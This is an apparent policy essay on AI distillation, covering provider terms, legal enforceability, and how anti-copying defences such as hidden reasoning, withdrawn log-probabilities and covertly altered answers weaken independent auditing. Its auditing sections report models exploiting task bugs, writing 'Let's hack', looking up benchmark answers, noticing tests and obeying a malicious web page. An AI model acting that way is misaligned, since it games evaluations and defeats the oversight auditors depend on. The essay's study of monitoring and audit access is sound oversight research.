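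Public datasets like these let other groups repeat a training run, change one thing and see what difference it makes. They also help groups that can't afford to pay experts for worked solutions or run reinforcement learning on a large model. Researchers can use the datasets to train small, capable models whose weights are available to inspect and retrain. Safety researchers need that access to study hidden traits or tamper resistance.

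Researchers also need to distil models to find out how dangerous distillation is. Gudibande and colleagues had to train models on ChatGPT's answers to discover the limits of imitating it. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, the legal commentator Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) argues that the US government's CAISI should study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities or strips away safeguards. If only the companies selling a model can run such tests on it, everyone else must rely on sellers with a stake in the results.

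### What the terms forbid

Most large providers restrict training on their models' outputs, but they differ in what they prohibit. The Anthropic wording below comes from *License to Distill*, an analysis by Variant, an investment firm that says the legality of distillation matters to its business. The other terms come from *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. Providers may have changed their terms since.

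| Provider | Terms as of | Rule on training other models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2026 | No building "a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" |
| OpenAI | March 2023 | No using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| Google (Gemini API) | May 2024 | No developing models that compete with the service |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | July 2024 | No using its data to create, train or improve any other AI service |
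| Meta (Llama 2, open weights) | July 2023 | No using output to improve any other large language model |
| Meta (Llama 3.1, open weights) | July 2024 | Allowed, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama" |
| Cohere (Aya Expanse, open weights) | October 2024 | No generating training data for commercial purposes |

A researcher may struggle to tell whether a project breaks these rules. Suppose a university trains a small tutoring model on Claude's answers and publishes its weights. The university doesn't sell anything, but someone could use the model instead of paying for Claude, so Anthropic might say the model competes with Claude. A rule like Microsoft's is clearer but covers more projects.

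An open-weight model can also come with such rules, as Llama 2 does. But its developer can't enforce the rules by closing an account, because people run the model on their own computers. Copies also circulate without their original licence terms.

### Could a company enforce these rules?

Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI providers' terms of use are enforceable. They wrote in 2024 that providers had suspended accounts but that none had sued for damages or a court order to enforce its terms.

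Copyright gives the companies little help. In the United States it requires a human author, and the Copyright Office won't register text that a machine produces without a person's creative control. Providers also generally assign any rights in an answer to the customer who requested it. Henderson and Lemley think a model's weights are probably unprotected too, because an automated process sets the numbers. If so, open-weight licences, which usually rely on copyright, are much harder to enforce.

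A company could sue for breach of contract instead. American courts usually treat terms of service as binding if the customer had reasonable notice of them. But federal copyright law overrides (preempts) some state contract claims, including some about material that copyright doesn't protect. Otherwise, a company could use a contract to recreate a right that Congress had chosen not to grant.

Courts disagree about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeals court held that an ordinary two-party contract isn't equivalent to copyright, because it binds only those who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website that accused Google of copying song lyrics from it in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court found that Genius was really trying to control copying. Henderson and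 Lemley see almost the same situation in distillation, where a company tries to control the copying of answers it doesn't own.

They consider bans on competition the weakest of the terms. A company can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it sells to everyone on the condition that nobody competes with it. Variant cautions that a copier challenging a ban on these grounds would have to show that it actually harmed competition, which may be hard when several companies offer similar models.

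A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If one group publishes a dataset it generated with a closed model, a second group that downloads the dataset may never have accepted the provider's terms.

Two court decisions in 2026 bear on these arguments but don't settle them. In March, a federal court returned Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic to state court. Reddit had sued Anthropic for collecting posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, and Anthropic had argued that copyright law preempted the claims. According to Variant, the court rejected that argument, at least for deciding which court should hear the case. The court's reasoning could help Anthropic enforce its own terms, but Anthropic would then have to contradict its argument about Reddit's.

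On 29 September, an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had trained a legal research tool on material from Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court found 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes original enough for copyright. The court held that using them to train a competing tool wasn't fair use, which allows some copying without permission.

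The ROSS decision may give AI companies little support against distillation, even though ROSS also learned from a rival's text. Thomson Reuters had a copyright to enforce because people wrote the headnotes, whereas a company that owns a teacher model usually has none in the model's answers. The court also stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. If other courts extend the decision to generative AI, it could hurt AI companies, which rely on fair use to defend their own training on other people's writing.

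Companies have a much stronger case against someone who gets access by deception. The US Supreme Court decided in 2021 that people don't break the main federal anti-hacking law just by misusing information they are allowed to see. But Sokhansanj and Variant think returning under a false identity after a ban could break it. So the law already offers some basis for treating a researcher with an honest account differently from a company with thousands of fake ones.

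Congress could change this. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which proposes sanctions. Sokhansanj accepts that sanctions may be useful, but worries about defining distillation itself as trade secret theft. The definition is aimed at foreign companies, but private plaintiffs could also use it to sue domestic researchers and competitors.

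### Burdens that don't need a court

A rule against distillation can stop a research project even if the rule is unenforceable in court. A provider can close an account without suing anyone, and a university may reject a project that appears to break a contract. Companies in China are harder to deter because US courts would struggle to enforce a judgment against them. The rules may deter cautious academics more than the large copiers they were written to stop.

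Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared five providers' terms in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* and found many other uncertainties. OpenAI, for example, required its review and approval for uses related to national security, but the researchers found no direct link for requesting one. Some terms could rule out experiments that involve deceiving participants, or attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Google's rules were spread over several documents. Because providers can change their terms at any time, a funded project might be forbidden halfway through.

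Most of these restrictions have nothing to do with distillation, but they add to the work of finding out what is allowed. Newman and Sawicki (2026) note in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that users seldom read or understand such terms, even though the terms can radically alter users' rights.

Anthropic's stricter identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups burden the people who do open research. A large university can probably pass them easily, but an independent researcher without an institutional address may find it harder.

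The evidence for all these burdens is thin. Davidson and colleagues analysed documents rather than researchers' experiences, and suggest interviews as a next step. Henderson and Lemley argue that restrictive terms "chill good faith research", but they don't count abandoned projects. The move from OpenAI's model in *Alpaca* to Chinese teacher models in *OpenThoughts* and *NaturalThoughts* fits that argument, but it also has a simpler explanation, which is that QwQ-32B and R1 show their full reasoning and closed models usually don't. A survey of researchers could record which teacher model they wanted, which one they used and why.

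Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to providers' terms, modelled on academic licences for software and datasets, that would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight. This could remove much of the uncertainty, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem with distillation. A study like *OpenThoughts* has to publish its training data so that others can reproduce it. If the teacher were a leading closed model, any company could download the traces without opening an account with the provider. The provider could limit this risk by permitting publication only for older models, or by keeping the data in a controlled system for approved researchers, but either condition would make the research less open.

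### What a low false-positive rate leaves out

The companies reply that they aren't trying to stop legitimate distillation. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make outputs less useful to illicit copiers without making Claude worse for legitimate customers. But the Frontier Model Forum's definition of authorised distillation covers only distillation within a company or under an open model's permissive licence, so an academic who wants to distil a closed model would need the owner's permission.

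Anthropic can also cite its extraction classifier's false-positive rate, which is below 0.1%, or fewer than 1,000 mistakes per million honest requests. If these were spread evenly, most researchers would barely notice them. Someone who made 1.2 million requests, one for each example in the *OpenThoughts* dataset, would lose at most about 1,200 answers. If they were still charged for the blocked requests, at an illustrative price of five cents each, they would lose at most about $60.

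The mistakes probably aren't spread evenly, however. People who study how models reason are more likely to send requests that resemble extraction attempts. Suppose they send 2,000 of the million requests but receive half of the false flags:

| Honest users | Requests | Wrongly blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers studying reasoning | 2,000 | 500 | 25% |
| Everyone else | 998,000 | 500 | 0.05% |
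| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The overall rate is still 0.1%, but the researchers lose a quarter of their requests. They may also face stricter usage limits because they appear to be making repeated attempts. These numbers are invented. Anthropic could check for such a pattern by publishing error rates by account type.

A low false-positive rate doesn't show that resistance does little harm to open research. A false positive is a request that the classifier wrongly identifies as distillation. If an academic really is trying to collect Claude's reasoning to train a student model, blocking the request counts as a correct detection, so even a classifier that never made a mistake would stop that project.

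Covertly altered answers could do more damage than blocked ones, because a researcher knows when a request fails but may not notice misleading reasoning in a dataset. If a provider sent altered answers to flagged accounts, as Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose, a wrongly flagged researcher could publish false conclusions about how well a training method works.

### Who gains when copying gets harder?

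Companies have a reasonable argument for protecting their investment. Suppose one spends $1 billion developing a capability and $100 million on safeguards, while a rival copies the capability for $200 million and spends nothing on safeguards. The rival can charge less, which puts pressure on the first company to cut safety spending. Preventing the copying would relieve that pressure. But the company could spend the extra revenue on anything, so the argument would be stronger if protected companies were required to maintain safeguards.

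Protection also makes it harder for newcomers to catch up. Variant says distillation helps offset the leading companies' greater resources, because it lets a challenger build a competitive model for much less. Established challengers have used it too. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that Musk said AI companies generally distil one another's models. If distillation multiplies effective computing power several times, as Epoch AI guesses, a small American company that can no longer distil loses the same advantage as a Chinese one.

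Critics also see a double standard. Henderson and Lemley point out that AI companies trained on billions of web pages, often without permission, and now forbid others to learn from the results. Anthropic successfully defended its training on books as fair use, but later paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated copies. Sokhansanj warns that letting these companies learn from everyone else while giving them broad rights to stop others from doing the same would concentrate economic power further.

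The companies could reply that a chatbot trained on Claude's answers may replace Claude, whereas one trained on novels doesn't replace the novels. The difference is real, but it concerns lost sales rather than safety. The argument also doesn't apply to most academic work, since a 7-billion-parameter student trained to test a data recipe is unlikely to take many customers from a leading model.

Some forms of resistance entrench large companies more than others. Closing fraudulent accounts makes mass copying harder but leaves an honest start-up or university with the access it paid for. A legal right over a model's outputs would apply to everyone who uses them, including people who never dealt with the provider. The safety case supports closing accounts much more strongly than it supports a legal right, because the copying that most worries Anthropic involves fake accounts and enormous numbers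 of requests.

### Reliance on Chinese teachers

When American companies hide their models' reasoning and restrict its use, researchers have a reason to choose teacher models without these limits. Alibaba and DeepSeek made the teachers for the two reasoning datasets described above. Businesses are making a similar choice. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found in November 2026 that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. According to Variant, even Thinking Machines, an American AI company, distilled open Chinese models for its model Inkling.

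Researchers can keep using weights they have already downloaded, but they may not get the next generation of models on the same terms. The committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A student model may also learn its teacher model's political omissions. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

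Successful resistance could also weaken these teachers. If Chinese open-weight models owe part of their ability to Claude or GPT, academics who train on them get some of that ability second-hand. Blocking the original copying would then leave both researchers and attackers with less capable open models. Variant expects American companies to lobby for a ban on using Chinese models in the United States. If the ban covered universities, researchers there would lose their current teachers without gaining access to American ones.

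Sokhansanj reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described legitimate distillation as a "vital part" of creating open models. The committees recommend building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. If that alternative showed its reasoning and its licence allowed distillation, researchers would have less need to copy closed models. Chinese companies could distil it too, so its developer would have to leave out any capability it wanted to keep from spreading.

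## What does resistance cost auditing and oversight?

Auditors check whether a model is as capable and as safe as its developer claims, and many use the same interface as any customer. They have to test the closed model itself, whereas a researcher who can't use it as a teacher can often choose an open one instead. Hidden reasoning, missing log-probabilities and limits on bulk queries each weaken some of the auditors' tests. Covertly altered answers are a more serious problem, since an auditor may publish a false result without realising it.

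### What an auditor needs to see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Benchmarks, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
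| White-box | Read the weights and activations, and retrain the model | Searches for dormant capabilities, study of internal mechanisms |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documentation and internal test results | Tracing a fault to a decision in development |

An auditor who can only send queries can show that a model has a fault by finding an example, but can't show that the fault is absent. Casper and colleagues consider a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Queries could produce many conversations in which it doesn't. An auditor who could also read the model's activations would have much stronger evidence that it doesn't flatter users this way if no classifier could tell from those activations whether the user was conservative or liberal.

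Retraining matters because a model that gives no dangerous answers may still have dangerous knowledge, as models treated with RMU did. A developer who knows an auditor's questions in advance can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Auditors' access would be limited even without defences against copying, because developers also withhold weights and internal documents for fear of leaks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reported that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly accessible products. A defence that makes the public interface less informative therefore further reduces the little evidence these assessors have.

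### Hidden reasoning and signs of deception

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning traces as valuable but fragile evidence about a model's intentions. Models exploiting a flaw in a task have written "Let's hack" in their traces, and one that followed instructions on a malicious web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. An automated monitor can flag such passages. Traces can also show that a test is faulty, or that the model has noticed it is being tested and may be behaving differently as a result.

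A provider that replaces traces with summaries to give copiers less training material also hides this evidence from its customers. A summary might mention that the model tried several solutions but leave out the sentence in which it decided to cheat.

Traces are most informative on hard tasks, because current models generally have to write down intermediate results to complete long chains of reasoning. The *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, describes an experiment in which models used clues. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, its trace almost always revealed enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had used the clue. An innocent-looking trace on an easy task is much weaker evidence, because the model may not have needed to write anything down.

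METR (2026) later showed how much a result can depend on recognising cheating. It tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. The model often exploited bugs or broke the rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
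| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | not given |

METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. An evaluator who had missed the cheating would have reported a figure more than 20 times the one from METR's standard method.

METR could read the model's raw reasoning, but it doesn't say how many cheats it could have caught without that access. Some were visible in the model's actions, such as code that extracted a task's hidden answers. NIST, the US standards agency, gives another example, in which the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Hiding reasoning traces therefore removes some of the evidence of cheating and probably more of the evidence about motives.

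### How evaluators have obtained traces

Some evaluators have read reasoning traces that the public can't see. In 2025, METR based its assessments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on the models' reasoning. OpenAI supplied raw traces for GPT-5.6 Sol through an API under a non-disclosure agreement. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that several developers also shared internal models and their raw traces with METR for a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access when a particular safety question justifies it.

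Davies and Bearman want developers to give raw traces to qualified third parties, including governments and accredited researchers. They don't propose releasing the traces publicly, partly because other developers could train on them and partly because traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer omits.

Publishing all traces could also harm oversight. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers might then train models to write safe-looking reasoning to avoid embarrassment or legal trouble, which would make the traces less reliable. For this reason, they make no recommendation for or against showing traces to users. Keeping traces from the public can therefore help preserve them as evidence, if the developer doesn't train them to look harmless and someone independent can read them.

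Access to traces is also becoming less useful. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' and that it could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind also reported more difficulty with Gemini 4 Argon, though it still found the model's traces legible and informative. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically to reason in a way monitors can follow improved monitoring in several settings. It is unclear whether the improvement would survive further training or a deliberate attempt at evasion.

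Resistance to copying could make this decline worse. If a model did more of its reasoning in its internal activations, copiers would have less text to collect, so a developer worried about distillation would have one more reason to accept a design that auditors can't read.

### What missing log-probabilities hide

Providers that withdrew log-probabilities to prevent extraction also removed a cheap way to detect when a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that requests a single token and compares its average log-probability over time. The test can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as other methods.

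To see why text is a poor substitute, suppose an update lowers the probability of "yes" in answer to some question from 62% to 60%. An auditor who sees the probabilities can notice the change after a few requests, allowing for a little random variation. An auditor who sees only the answers has to count how often the model says "yes". For the difference to reach two standard errors, they need n answers from before the update and n from after it, where

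n = 4 × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.02² ≈ 4,800

That makes about 9,500 requests instead of a handful, and a provider may mistake that many repeated questions for copying.

Log-probabilities can also help customers detect when a provider has substituted a cheaper model for the one they paid for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls them the strongest software signal of substitution, but the auditor also needs a trusted copy of the real model for comparison. Tests that use only text have since improved. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual responses that would be unusual for the claimed model. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest services. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Those tests used models that many companies host, but nobody outside the developer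 has a reference copy of a closed frontier model.

Auditors also need to check whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, since its score would then overstate its skill. Membership inference can test this if the interface gives probabilities for text that the auditor supplies. Suppose the model gives each token of a 50-token question a probability of 0.4, compared with 0.2 for similar new questions. The difference is obvious from the probabilities, but the model's chance of writing the whole question word for word is 0.4⁵⁰, or about one in 10²⁰. Without probabilities, the auditor would probably find no sign that the model had memorised the question. However, most membership inference tests do little better than chance on large models' pretraining data, which limits what auditors lose when they can't get probabilities.

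### Large evaluations look like copying

Auditors testing an ability send many similar prompts aimed at it, and so do people trying to copy it. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and for traffic on the scale of a large business. An auditor who opens an account on a model's release day and runs several benchmarks could match both descriptions.

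Even routine auditing methods can look suspicious. For example, the Frontier Model Forum lists automated grading as a copying method. Audits and copying can also involve similar numbers of responses. The experiments in *API-TAIL* collected 143,955 responses, almost as many as the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026. The *API-TAIL* responses came from several models and services, so no single provider saw them all, but a thorough study of one model could easily be as large.

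If the provider closes the account, the auditor loses time and perhaps the whole study. But they at least know what happened, so they can appeal or report that the evaluation is incomplete.

### Covertly altered answers

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the provider gives the auditor the same answers it gives everyone else.

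The American agencies recommend a defence that would undermine auditing. In an advisory, they tell AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers so that copying is less useful. The agencies also say the copiers have sophisticated ways of checking answers for such defences, so the alterations must be subtle enough to pass a professional quality check. An auditor is likely to miss them too.

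Anthropic had already built a related defence. In March 2026, it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Inside Claude Code* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the leak and blamed human error. In the code, the developer alex000kim (2026) found a setting that makes Anthropic's servers add invented tool definitions to a session without informing the user. Anyone who recorded the session to train a model would also record tools that don't exist. A second mechanism replaced the text Claude writes between tool calls with a summary.

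Libon and colleagues cite the leak as evidence that providers already use output perturbation. The code alone is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Anthropic could switch the invented tools on or off remotely, and the summaries applied only to its own staff. But the leak shows that a provider can change a model's inputs as well as its outputs. If a model tried to use an invented tool during an audit, the auditor might record a reasoning failure that the provider had caused. The code added the tools only in Claude Code, so a test through the ordinary API would have missed any effect on Claude Code's users.

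The clearest case of covertly weakened answers was aimed at frontier AI development rather than distillation. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's 319-page system card said that Fable would give less effective help with such development, including building systems for training large models. Anthropic would do this by modifying prompts, steering the model's activations or making small changes to its weights, and users wouldn't see it, according to the passage (quoted in Willison, 2026). The same passage described Anthropic's interventions against distillation as visible.

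Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. But some evaluators focus on the abilities at issue, and METR treats the automation of AI research as one of its two main threats. Unless Anthropic had exempted it, an evaluator testing that ability could have received weakened answers to a large share of its requests, and would have concluded that the model was less dangerous than it was.

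Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Its explanation, which Willison also quotes, gives the best argument for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so it blocks fewer honest requests. The same argument applies to copying, because someone copying a model who sees an error message can switch methods at once. But this argument covers only the number of honest users affected, not how badly a hidden change can mislead them.

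### How large is the error?

Suppose a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly. The provider mistakes the auditor for a copier and alters a tenth of the answers, and only 50% of those are correct. The auditor measures

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%

In general, if the true score is a, the score on altered answers is b and the provider alters a share q, the measured score is too low by q(a − b):

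| Share of answers altered | Measured score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | 0.3 points |
| 10% | 77% | 3 points |
| 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| 100% | 50% | 30 points |

Asking more questions doesn't help, because it makes the auditor more certain of a score that ordinary users don't get. The auditor's 95% confidence interval around 77% would run from about 74.4% to 79.6% with 1,000 questions, and from about 76.2% to 77.8% with 10,000. The auditor would also send more traffic that looks like copying.

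An error of three percentage points can change a conclusion. A rival model accurately measured at 78% would appear better than this one. If the provider began altering answers halfway through a long study, the auditor might report that the model had become worse. The most dangerous errors would come in tests of harmful abilities. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on such a test, a model with a true score of 62% should get them. But if its score on a tenth of the questions fell to 30%, it would measure 58.8% and would seem not to need the safeguards.

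The auditor could look for alterations by sending the same questions from a second account with no visible connection to the first. But a provider may treat coordinated accounts as further evidence of a copying campaign. Using a false name would also increase the auditor's legal risk, since LawAI says false identities could support a civil or criminal claim.

### Special access for evaluators

Providers could register audit accounts, exempt them from bulk-query limits and altered answers, and give them raw traces and log-probabilities. This would solve most of the problems for evaluators that a provider trusts. But the provider would also know who was testing its model, and a dishonest provider could give registered accounts better or safer answers than it gives everyone else. The auditor would then again measure a model that other people don't use. Unannounced checks from ordinary accounts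 could reveal this, but only if the provider's defences didn't interfere with them.

Confidential access also gives the provider some control over what the public learns. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the staff didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns people not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's published report on GPT-5 left out some longer excerpts of the model's reasoning. METR's Lucas Sato says the omissions had no effect on the conclusions, but readers can't check that.

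Evaluators working inside a company could see more. METR says deep access to internal systems is the only way to check whether models are merely getting better at evading a company's monitors. Casper and colleagues suggest having auditors work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, and compare this to on-site nuclear inspections. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any test on the model through a special interface but can't copy its weights.

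These arrangements would let auditors do the work without making the model easier for outsiders to copy, but they are still at an early stage. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says outside evaluators haven't yet tried white-box testing on closed models. It proposes more than 20 business days for such work, which could be hard to fit in before a release. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An embedded evaluator may also hesitate to criticise a company that controls their access.

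### Disclosure and safe harbours

A provider can help auditors it has never met by disclosing that it alters some answers. In the worked example, suppose the provider said that it alters at most a tenth of any account's answers and never improves them. An auditor who measured 77% could then calculate that the true score was between 77% and about 85.6% (77 / 0.9). If the provider disclosed only that it had a defence, the auditor would know that the score might be wrong but not by how much. Full disclosure would also help copiers decide how many answers to recheck.

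Auditors can account for a safeguard's effect on test results when the safeguard is visible, as they did with Fable 5's other restrictions. Anthropic's classifiers blocked many questions about biology and cybersecurity, and evaluators could choose to send those to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when it included Opus's answers, and 55.56% when it counted every refusal as a failure. Together, the two scores show how much the restrictions affect the result, though neither measures Fable's ability alone. If the safeguard had been hidden, Vals AI would have had only one score and no reason to doubt it.

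Evaluators had to search for even the visible switches because Claude Code recorded them in a separate log instead of in the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private tests because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

Legal protection would address researchers' fear of punishment. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that companies often claimed to support independent testing without stating clearly when it would break their rules. Some used their terms to deter it. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, threatened to suspend or take legal action against researchers who investigated copyright. The paper proposes a safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

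A safe harbour would help an auditor whose bulk queries look like copying, but the provider would still have to decide who is acting in good faith. Anyone copying a model could call the work an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who follow established practices. A safe harbour also wouldn't prevent altered answers unless it explicitly forbade them, and it wouldn't give anyone access to hidden reasoning.

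### Journalists and unaffiliated researchers

Most of these remedies work best for a small group of established organisations. A journalist investigating a company may not want to register with it, and can't reasonably agree to let it approve the article. An unaffiliated researcher may have no institution to vouch for them and may lack the accreditation needed for a conditional safe harbour. Companies are also unlikely to give either of them internal access.

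Yet these people can find problems that official evaluators miss, partly because the company doesn't know what they are looking for. They use ordinary accounts and depend on getting the model's normal answers. Letting providers refuse suspicious requests openly, but forbidding them from secretly weakening answers, would protect these people most. They would still lack raw traces and might lose their accounts, but a hidden defence wouldn't cause them to publish a false score.

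Outsiders would have trouble confirming that a provider followed this rule. An evaluator inside the company could inspect the systems that alter answers and report publicly whether any of them do so without notifying the user.
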